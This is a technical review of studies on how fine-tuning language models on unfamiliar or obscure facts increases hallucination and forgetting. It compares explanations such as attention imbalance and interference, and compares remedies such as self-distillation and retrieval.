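*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) edited a model's weights along directions that have little effect on its overall loss. Facts in common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed less than facts in rarer ones. The frequency ranking of relations was approximate and came from a different model.

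Another possible explanation for the result is frequency shock, which can make a fine-tuned model under-predict common answers. In the updating experiments, 150 of the 650 training pairs for a single update teach one false answer, so the model may give that answer too often and common answers such as "United States" too rarely. Counting how often the model gave the false answer to other questions would test this.

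The difference between true and false training facts could explain why updates to popular facts might spread more errors, if they do. In the one-layer model of Ghosal and colleagues, training on a true, strongly stored fact moves attention towards the subject. Their formula gives the opposite result for a false answer, although they don't apply it to one. Suppose the subject points to the true answer with strength *S* and doesn't point to the false one, the model gives the true answer a probability of *q*, and the prompt token doesn't yet point to either. Then

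s_rel − p_rel = −*qS*,

so attention moves away from the subject, and it moves further when the true fact is more strongly stored. With equally divided attention and only two possible answers, the result is about −8.9 for a strength of 9 and −0.8 for a strength of 1.2. Teaching a model that the capital of France is Lyon could thus do more harm than teaching it a falsehood about an obscure district, even though true facts about France make good training examples.

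The anchors are consistent with this, because they keep the model's predictions stable on popular facts that the update doesn't contradict. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in the three models they checked, updates to popular facts changed attention to the entity in questions one link away more than updates to rare facts did. But they measured only the size of the change, not its direction, and the pattern was inconsistent at greater distances. The one-layer model also can't explain why errors spread to other relations. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that popular facts share internal representations with many other facts, so changing one disturbs the rest.

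## Tests of what goes wrong inside the model

A fine-tuned model may get a familiar question wrong because it has stopped attending to the question's subject, which Ghosal and colleagues proved can happen in a one-layer transformer. Another possible cause is interference, in which learning new facts disturbs stored facts with similar internal representations. The model may also have learned to answer whether or not it has an answer stored, as Schulman conjectured.

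These explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions about a new fact whose subject has a meaningless name, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

| Explanation | Training facts that should do harm | Effect of meaningless names | Where errors should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention imbalance | Those whose subject points only weakly to the answer | As harmful as realistic names | All questions of the same type, starting with weakly stored facts |
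| Interference | New facts about subjects that resemble known ones | Nearly harmless | Questions about similar subjects |
| Guessing | Any fact the model hasn't stored | As harmful as realistic names | Any question, especially unfamiliar ones |

### Attention in real models

Ghosal and colleagues measured attention in the two copies of Llama they fine-tuned on PopQA-Controlled. For each test question, they took the most attention any token of the subject's name received and averaged this over the heads in each layer. The FT-Top copy attended more to the subject than the FT-Bottom copy, as their theory predicts. They compared only the two fine-tuned copies, so it is unclear whether obscure facts lowered attention or popular facts raised it. Attention and accuracy could also have changed together for some other reason.

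Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study, and continued the pretraining of a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on biographies of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of these 2,000 people and tested it on the other half. In some training sets, they replaced the known people in one kind of question, such as those about universities, with people the model had never read about. When all the training facts of one kind were new, accuracy on test questions of that kind fell by more than half. It fell less for other kinds of question and for real facts from EntityQuestions.

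As the share of new facts rose, the model attended less to the person's name when it began its answer, and made more errors. A few new facts did little harm when the training set also contained known facts of the same kind, but severe harm when it didn't. The set without those known facts was also smaller, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the result fits the claim by Ghosal and colleagues that well-stored facts pull attention back to the subject, and their finding that a random half of PopQA worked nearly as well as the popular half.

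For the intervention, Dang and colleagues penalised the model for changing the outputs of its attention layers. This greatly reduced errors on questions of the affected kind and on the real facts. But on the real facts, attention to the name fell further than it had without the penalty, even though this drop in attention was supposed to cause the errors.

They point out that training on known facts normally raises attention to names, and that the penalty prevents this. When they applied the penalty to a model trained only on known facts, attention to names fell by 9.2% and accuracy by 3.7%. That explains the lower attention, but not why accuracy improved despite it. An attention layer's output depends on both what it reads from each token and how it divides its attention, so the penalty constrains both. The penalty may also have made the new facts harder to learn, which could reduce the harm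 under any of the three explanations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changes in the attention layers' outputs matter, but weaker evidence that reduced attention to the name causes the harm.

Dang and colleagues also studied how errors spread between reasoning tasks. After the model trained on new facts in one task, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Attention imbalance could explain this, because questions with similar wording share the tokens that draw attention away from the name. Interference could too, if similar wording gives questions similar internal representations. A general habit of guessing shouldn't depend so much on the wording.

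### Invented places and random identifiers

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues varied the names instead of the questions. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% within two epochs, as the model learned the question format, then fell about 15 points, to 78%, as it learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on the known facts finished at 95.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, with losses of 11–12 points.

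To find out which property of the new facts caused the hallucination, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country at random. They gave some places realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were worded the same way for both groups, and the model learned all the new facts in each.

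Learning a million places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on the held-out facts by 39 points. Learning places with random identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4 points, whether the model learned a thousand or a million. Kaplan and colleagues then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of the realistic ones with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar the base model's representations of these names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts.

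| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model stored a million facts about identifiers with little loss, which rules out a simple lack of capacity. Frequency shock can't explain the difference either, because both kinds of place had the same countries as answers. In a further test with a million facts, replacing the countries with invented ones or random labels made almost no difference. The drop was still 38–41 points for realistic place names and about 4 for identifiers.

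The simplest version of the guessing explanation also fails, since training on a million unknown facts should have taught the model to guess regardless of what the places were called. But the model may have learned to guess only for certain kinds of names. All the identifiers begin with "Loc_", so it could easily have treated them as a separate case. The intermediate names don't settle this, because replacing each piece of a name also makes it easier to recognise as artificial. Checking the wrong answers would be a better test. If interference is responsible, the model should tend to place a real city in the countries it has learned for the most similar invented names.

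Kaplan and colleagues also tracked how far the model's representations of the held-out places moved during training. In the first epoch, they moved by about 5% for both kinds of name. After that, the shift stayed at about 5% for identifiers but grew to about 11% for realistic names. This is what interference predicts, though it doesn't prove that the movement caused the errors.

### Why similar names would interfere

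To explain these results, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a single matrix that links subjects to answers. Each subject *x* has a key *k*_x, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and each answer *y* has a list *u*_y. The memory adds up one term for each stored fact:

*W* = Σₓ *u*_a(x) *k*_xᵀ,

where *a*(*x*) is the answer stored for subject *x*. Asked about *x*, the model gives each answer the score *u*_yᵀ *W* *k*_x and picks the highest.

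The value matrix in the one-layer model of Ghosal and colleagues works similarly, but there each subject is entirely separate from the others. Here, similar subjects have overlapping keys. Suppose the model learns a new fact with subject *j* and answer *a*. For an old subject *h*, this changes the score of answer *y* by

η ⟨*u*_y, *u*_a − *ū*⟩ · ⟨*k*_j, *k*_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, *ū* is the average of the answers the model currently expects for *j*, and ⟨ , ⟩ measures the overlap between two lists. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan too, because the two keys overlap. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece has much less effect on Milan, because those keys overlap less.

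The old fact is lost when some other answer overtakes the correct one. After many new facts, the chance of this is roughly

P(*h* is lost) ≈ *g*(*m* / (η √(*S*/*d*))), with *S* = Σⱼ ⟨*k*_j, *k*_h⟩².

Here *m* is the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, *d* is the number of entries in a key, and *g* is a decreasing function. The formula predicts that the model will first lose facts it held weakly (small *m*) and facts with many close neighbours among the new facts (large *S*).

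There is some evidence for the first prediction. When Qwen2.5 1.5B learned unknown facts, its accuracy fell from its level before fine-tuning by about 13 points on HighlyKnown questions and about 21 points on MaybeKnown ones. But attention imbalance predicts this as well. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, by contrast, stayed near 14% when the training set included unknown facts, but dropped to 4–5% when it contained only HighlyKnown ones. Ye and colleagues likewise found that training on the best-known facts was a poor way to bring out weakly known ones, so some losses on weakly known facts must have another cause.

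The second prediction separates the explanations better, and the experiment with intermediate names supports it. That experiment varied how much the new names resembled real places overall. A more direct test would check whether a single trained model makes its errors on the real places with the most similar new neighbours.

The formula makes a wrong prediction if one inserts the measured similarities directly. An average similarity of 0.45 implies an average square of at least 0.2, so *S* would be at least 200,000 for a million identifiers. For 10,000 realistic names, *S* can't exceed 10,000, because no squared similarity is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts far more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the realistic names. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all the model's inputs and doesn't cause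 interference. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts which conditions do more harm, and they note that its derivation assumes every new fact has a different answer, which wasn't true in their experiments.

The formula also doesn't determine whether popular facts are safer. They probably have a larger lead over rival answers, which protects them, but they may also have more close neighbours, which would put them at risk. The formula is therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that facts with popular answers were more vulnerable, although that finding concerns answers, while the overlap in the formula is between subjects.

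### Whether obscurity alone does the damage

A random identifier is more obscure than any real person, because the pretraining text presumably never mentioned it. If obscurity were enough to do harm, training on a million facts about such identifiers should have done severe harm. The result also counts against the simplest version of the one-layer account of attention. The experimenters chose the countries at random, so neither Bergadena nor Loc_fcfb46ee gives any clue to its country. On that account, training on either kind of name should have drawn attention away from subjects and done similar harm.

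The names of real obscure people, however, are more like Bergadena than like an identifier. Edwin Wallock's first name and surname both resemble those of people in the model's training data, so learning his occupation could well disturb what the model has stored about those people.

A fact's obscurity may also affect how much training on it changes the model. In the formula for the change in score, *u*_a − *ū* shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the right answer. Training on a well-known fact therefore changes the memory very little, while training on an obscure one changes it more, even if the model had partly stored it. On this reading, fine-tuning on obscure facts does harm because the model has more left to learn about people whose names resemble those it already knows. This would produce the gradual effect that Ghosal and colleagues found, without any loss of attention.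 Kaplan and colleagues didn't compare rare facts with frequent ones, so the connection is only an inference from their formula.

### Training only part of the model

Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, but trained only some of the weights.

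| Weights trained | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on known training facts | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers, output weights only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward layers, input weights only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

Training the attention layers did almost no damage, and training the feed-forward layers did all of it. This does not necessarily refute the attention account, because the model with trainable attention layers could have scored well simply by learning almost nothing new. It had learned only 1% of the unknown facts, and the damage follows the number of new facts learned quite closely. A straight line between the first and fourth rows predicts held-out accuracy of 91.9% for the second row and 89.4% for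 the third, close to the measured values.

The pattern is less regular than Kaplan and colleagues suggest. When they trained only one of the four sets of attention weights, the model learned even fewer unknown facts (about 0.5%), but held-out accuracy was 90.1% for two of the sets and about 92.6% for the other two. Accuracy on the known training facts was lower too, so some of the lower held-out accuracy is probably because the model learned the question format less well.

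The experiment also didn't create the conditions in which attention imbalance should be strongest. Half the training facts were well known, which should have limited the imbalance. The model has to learn a stock answer before the imbalance can develop, and freezing most of the network may prevent that.

The feed-forward result is more of a problem for the attention account, because the full loss occurred while the attention weights were frozen. The damage therefore doesn't require changes to those weights. Attention patterns could still have changed, though, because each attention layer takes its input from the output of the feed-forward layers below it. Kaplan and colleagues could test this by measuring attention to the subject in the model whose feed-forward layers they trained. Zucchet and colleagues made such a measurement in their smaller model and found that attention patterns hardly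 changed while recall of old facts collapsed.

The split between the two kinds of layer doesn't hold in larger models either. Kaplan and colleagues report that in models with 7–8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting, and only training a single set of them did. Large enough attention layers can evidently learn enough new facts to cause forgetting.

The freezing results therefore show that the attention account can't be the whole explanation, though they don't refute it. The two accounts may apply to different kinds of training. Attention imbalance seems more likely in PopQA-Controlled, where a model can get every training question right without reading the name. Interference seems more likely when a model learns that a million invented places lie in randomly chosen countries, because it has to read every name.

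The amount of training also differed. Dang and colleagues usually stopped after three epochs, although their model needed about 20 to learn most of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained until their model had learned nearly all of its new facts.

### Keeping the model's predictions stable

A developer who wants the model to learn new facts can't simply freeze the layers that store them. Kaplan and colleagues instead used self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a copy, and then trained on all the facts with the loss

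total loss = task loss + λ · D(copy ‖ model),

where the second term measures how far the model's predictions on the training examples have moved from the copy's. With λ = 1, the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary fine-tuning. Held-out accuracy finished at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, instead of falling by 15.

Methods that restrict the weights worked much less well. LoRA did best of these, at 83.4%. Penalising changes to the weights gave 80.9%, or 82.6% when the penalty was larger for the weights that seemed most important to known facts. Kaplan and colleagues take this as support for interference. Self-distillation directly limits changes in the scores of competing answers, while a general penalty on the weights doesn't distinguish changes that affect similar subjects from harmless ones.

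In the experiment with 10,000 realistic place names, they also tried holding steady only the predictions for the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position. This was enough to reduce the loss from about 10 points to 3. Choosing 76 tokens at random gave no benefit. Self-distillation also kept the representations of held-out places from moving beyond the initial 5%.

This is strong evidence that self-distillation works, but it doesn't favour the interference explanation as clearly as Kaplan and colleagues suggest. Penalising changes in the model's predictions should also discourage a habit of guessing, and it would counteract frequency shock by keeping common answers probable. The penalty acts on the model's output, where all these problems eventually appear.

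The benefit also carried over to a more typical fine-tuning dataset. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, and tested it on 229 facts it had reliably recalled beforehand. Final accuracy was 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation, and 86.0% when they trained only the attention layers. The last two differ by only about two questions. But a judge model chose the self-distilled model's responses over the reference responses 52.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for the attention-only model, so freezing the other layers may have made the responses somewhat worse.

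### Whether the lost answer is still stored

Interference, like attention imbalance, can make a model give a wrong answer while the right one is still in its weights. In the associative memory, learning about Bergadena adds a new term to *W*. The term that links Milan to Italy is still there, but another answer now scores higher. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the errors they measured may be failures of recall.

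Dang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that the facts survive. They fine-tuned a model only on unknown facts, then on a small number of known facts at the end, a method they call KnownPatch. When known facts made up 20% of the training data, the model did nearly as well on questions about the invented people as one trained entirely on known facts, and slightly better on the real-world questions. It did much worse when they shuffled the same known facts in with the unknown ones. Attention to names also recovered when the known facts came last.

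The test facts appeared in neither part of the fine-tuning data, so the model couldn't have relearned them from it. KnownPatch even helped with kinds of questions that the added facts didn't cover. Most of the test facts must therefore have remained in the weights, at least after a few epochs of training. This may not hold if training continues until the model has learned all the new facts.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined how probable the right answer still is when a model gives a wrong one, using the instruction-following versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they collected 500 wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. They ranked every token in the model's vocabulary by its probability at the start of the answer and found the rank of the true answer's first token. They treated PopQA facts as obscure and TriviaQA facts as well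 known.

| Model | Median rank, PopQA | Median rank, TriviaQA | Ranked below 100, PopQA | Ranked below 100, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42 | 6 | 35% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 | 5 | 19% | 6% |

The true answer usually ranked near the top for TriviaQA questions and lower for PopQA questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that models still store the common facts they get wrong but are missing some of the obscure ones. If so, many errors about obscure subjects would be hard to undo because the model has no stored answer to recover.

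The ranks are weak evidence for that conclusion. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, so even rank 42 is very high, but a model can rank an answer highly just because it is the right kind of answer. A model that has no information about Edwin Wallock may still put "actor" near the top of its list of occupations. The two question sets also differ in style and subject matter, and PopQA includes many famous subjects. Sorting the PopQA errors by page views would have been a better test of popularity.

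Some of the paper's other figures also contradict each other. One table gives Mistral's overall accuracy as 52.3% before instruction tuning and 41.6% after. In another table, accuracy rises on both question sets, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. This is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the ranks, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Huang and colleagues studied models that their developers had already tuned for general use, and didn't select questions that the base models could answer. Some of the errors may therefore involve facts the models never knew. Kazemi and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of fine-tuning by comparing how often T5's top five answers included the right one before and after. Neither study tracked the rank of known answers while a model trained on obscure facts. Doing this for both popular and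 obscure test facts would show whether the correct answers fall just below a wrong answer or much further down the ranking.

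## Trials of teaching models rare facts by fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a model to teach it obscure facts. A company may want a chatbot that knows its products, and a hospital may want a model that knows the codes for rare symptoms. These developers can't train on famous facts instead.

### What filtering costs

If a developer keeps only popular facts in the fine-tuning set, the harm to users who ask about obscure subjects depends on whether the model has already stored the answers. If it has, training on popular facts can help it recall them, though experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that training on weakly known facts may help more. If it hasn't, the filtered training set won't supply them.

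Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an idea of how large that second drawback is in *Gradual Learning*. They sorted about 169,000 training questions into Gekhman and colleagues' four categories, then fine-tuned Qwen2 7B only on the MaybeKnown ones, which left out almost 98,000 WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts. The fine-tuned model answered 85% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly but only 1.6% of Unknown ones.

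They then tried to add back some of the omitted facts. They re-sorted the training questions using the fine-tuned model, then trained it further on the questions it now got right some of the time, plus a fifth of those it always got right. Overall accuracy rose from 33.0% to 33.8% for Qwen2 and from 39.2% to 39.6% for Llama 3 8B. On Unknown test questions, Qwen2 improved only from 1.6% to about 2.2%.

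Li and colleagues also report that the second stage increased the knowledge acquired from the training questions by 24%. The first stage added 15,533 to the number of these questions that the model always got right, and the second added another 3,732. The number of WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts hardly changed, from 97,841 before fine-tuning to 97,185 at the end. The movement out of those categories was also partly chance. After the first stage, 10,439 facts had moved up from them, but 5,285 moved up when the researchers just tested the original model twice. Training in stages slightly improves a model's recall of facts it half knows, but does very little for facts it doesn't know.

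A popularity filter would work somewhat differently, because it would also discard obscure facts that the model knows well. Its benefit may also be small, since a random half of PopQA worked almost as well as the popular half. A developer who tests mainly on famous subjects could easily miss the downside.

### Whether the model learns the facts

A model can memorise unfamiliar answers. Pletenev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on up to 500 facts it didn't know, and it learned all or nearly all of them in ten epochs. It also learned 98% of a set of 3,000. But they tested it on the same questions it had trained on, so these results don't show whether it could use the facts in any other way.

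In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events that took place after its pretraining. After 40 epochs, the model answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly.

To find out why, they fine-tuned nearly 700 Gemini models on different kinds of data, with about 10,000 characters of training text per fact. Question-answer pairs were the best format in almost every test. They even worked better than Wikipedia-style articles when the test was to fill a gap in such an article. Numbers, such as how many yellow cards a referee had issued, were harder for the models to learn than other facts, though their wrong answers usually had the right order of magnitude. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training rose too. The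 models often failed to use a new fact in multi-step reasoning even when they could state it.

Zhao and colleagues taught models invented facts about real subjects, all taken from very short Wikipedia articles, and about fictional ones. They found no clear difference between the real and fictional subjects. A little earlier training on a subject apparently doesn't make it much easier for a model to learn an unrelated new fact about it. The study didn't compare famous subjects with obscure ones.

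### Rare codes and common ones

Whether the model has seen the answer itself may matter more. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of 200 biomedical terms and their identifiers. Two sets used arbitrary codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), where tremor is HP:0001337, and the Gene Ontology, where nucleus is GO:0005634. The third paired proteins with gene symbols, such as TP53 for tumor protein p53. The researchers measured popularity by counting how often each identifier appears in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.

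| Identifiers | Average count in PubMed Central | Correct before training | Correct after training | Initial errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO codes | 1 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3% |
| Gene Ontology codes | 17 | 2.5% | 79.5% | 79% |
| Gene symbols | 1,856 | 71.0% | 93.5% | 83% |

Pericharla and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best for facts of medium frequency, because the model improved most on the Gene Ontology set. But the model already knew most of the gene symbols, so it had less room to improve on those. The shares in the last column account for this, and they rise with frequency across all the sets. When the model had to give the term for an identifier, the corresponding shares were 0%, 33% and 65%.

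The sets differ in more than frequency. A model can partly work out a gene symbol from the protein's name, which may be why only the gene set brought substantial gains on terms outside the training data. The two sets of arbitrary codes make a fairer comparison, but they still come from different fields. A better test would compare rare and common codes within the Gene Ontology. The data should allow this because the researchers drew their terms from 20 frequency bands.

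The poor result for HPO codes doesn't prove that the model couldn't learn them, because rare codes may need much more training. The learning rate was a hundredth of the one that Pletenev and colleagues used with the same model, and Pericharla and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for up to 100 epochs improved results on difficult HPO terms.

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) reports 0% retrieval for new entities with uncommon names. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on 1,260 question-answer pairs about a software library called Lamini. The model answered about 82% of the test questions correctly, but these closely resembled the training questions, so the researchers also tested it on 39 names of functions and parameters from the library.

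The researchers called 23 of the function names "common" because the name reveals the purpose, as with "cancel_job", and the other 16 "specific". The model correctly described 20 of the common functions but only 3 of the specific ones. For each function it had described correctly, the researchers then described a task and asked which function to use. The model answered correctly for 9 of the 20 common functions and none of the 3 specific ones.

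The 0% is therefore based on three names. It is also weak evidence about popularity, since "specific" means that the purpose is hard to guess, and the list includes the everyday word "improve". In the next, more informative test, the researchers offered the model the right name alongside similar alternatives, and it chose correctly for only one of the nine remaining functions. It had probably guessed from their names what many functions did, without learning much from the documentation.

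### What the model loses while learning

Pletenev and colleagues also measured the effect on other facts. Before and after fine-tuning, they sorted their test questions by whether the model answered them correctly under all, some or none of ten prompts. They added one or ten HighlyKnown facts for every new fact to some training sets. The table gives the percentage of facts that moved up a category, followed by the percentage that moved down.

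| New facts | No known facts added | One per new fact | Ten per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 up, 24.5 down | 5.1 up, 18.1 down | 6.8 up, 15.8 down |
| 100 | 6.7 up, 17.2 down | 8.3 up, 15.1 down | 7.1 up, 18.1 down |
| 500 | 9.6 up, 19.5 down | 10.0 up, 19.1 down | 8.9 up, 21.3 down |
| 3,000 | 22.2 up, 23.5 down | 22.9 up, 20.2 down | 16.3 up, 14.9 down |

Many of the gains in the last row are the taught facts themselves, which make up 14% of the questions.

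Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing in known facts, but their results support only a modest amount. Adding one known fact for each new fact reduced the losses at five of the six training set sizes they tried, while adding ten increased the losses at four of the six. With 3,000 new facts, adding ten for each gave the smallest loss, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts, which may be why it forgot less.

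The questions covered popular, moderately popular and obscure entities, but the reported results combine all three groups, so they don't show whether teaching obscure facts did more damage than teaching equally unknown facts about famous subjects.

Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to decline a question. It declined to answer about 15% of the questions before training, but almost none after training on ten or more new facts. Users who ask about obscure subjects therefore get wrong answers to questions the model might previously have declined. A developer could limit this by keeping some obscure questions in the training set with "I don't know" as the answer, as Kang and colleagues did, but the model wouldn't learn the answers to those questions.

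Fine-tuning can also make a model lose other rare facts. Before fine-tuning, Pericharla and colleagues' model gave the correct codes for 2.4% of about 1,600 Gene Ontology terms outside the training set. Afterward, it got three quarters of those previously correct codes wrong.

When a developer wants to teach a model obscure facts, early stopping doesn't solve this problem, because it protects the old facts largely by leaving the new ones unlearned. Self-distillation looks more promising because it still lets the model learn the new facts. Finishing training with a small set of known facts also helped in the experiments by Dang and colleagues. Developers could also try anchoring the model on popular facts or mixing in pretraining text, but the studies of those methods didn't test them on obscure facts that a developer wanted to add.

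### Looking the facts up instead

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember the facts. In *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024) tested 12 models to compare this method with fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, they had another model turn the summary at the top of each test subject's Wikipedia page into question-answer pairs. For retrieval, they put the summary itself in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on PopQA for three of the models.

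| Model | Neither | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 (1.6B) | 17.0% | 21.8% | 76.1% | 82.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 21.5% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 32.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

These retrieval scores apply only when the search always finds the right page. The best single search method ranked that page first for only 59% of PopQA questions. With that method and no fine-tuning, the three models scored 56–61%, still far above their scores with fine-tuning alone.

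Soudani and colleagues also split the questions into five bands by page views. Retrieval greatly improved accuracy on the least popular subjects, which models remember worst. Fine-tuning helped in every band and, for Mistral and Llama 3, helped most in the least popular one. Real search programs found the right page more often for obscure subjects than for famous ones, probably because fewer misleading pages mention the obscure subjects.

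The comparison somewhat favours retrieval, because the summary often contains the answer, while the generated training questions may not have covered the tested fact. Fine-tuning might work better if a developer wrote several questions about every important fact. But the study didn't measure how fine-tuning affected the model's knowledge of other subjects, and doing so would probably have made retrieval look better.

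Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at answering with retrieved text. With all its weights fine-tuned, StableLM2 answered 25.7% of PopQA questions correctly from memory, more than after training with a variant of LoRA. But its accuracy with the summary in the prompt fell to 32.5%, less than half that of the original model. The LoRA variant avoided such a large drop, but among models with 7 billion or more parameters, it lowered accuracy with retrieval in 10 of 15 comparisons, mostly by a small amount.

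Another improvement, which took less compute than fine-tuning, was to find the most relevant sentence in the retrieved documents and repeat it, or the document containing it, at the top of the prompt. The better of these two versions beat fine-tuning combined with ordinary retrieval in 15 of 16 comparisons, by up to about 6 points.

### Choosing a method

On this evidence, a developer who can supply documents should use retrieval for rare facts. If they also fine-tune the model, they can mainly teach it how to answer questions, using facts it at least partly knows, and should check afterwards that it still uses documents well.

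Retrieval isn't always practical, because it takes time and, as Pletenev and colleagues point out, some developers don't want to depend on an outside source of knowledge. If they must put the facts into the weights, the best-supported advice is to write them as question-answer pairs, teach no more of them than necessary, and mix in about one known fact for each new one. They should also test whether accuracy drops on facts outside the training set. Exact figures are better left in a database, because the Gemini models recalled numbers badly.

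The case for retrieval may now be weaker for obscure public facts. The models that Soudani and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the obscure Wikipedia facts they tried. To recall them, such a model may only need time to reason before it answers. This doesn't apply to a company's unpublished product details, because reasoning cannot recover facts that were never in the pretraining text.
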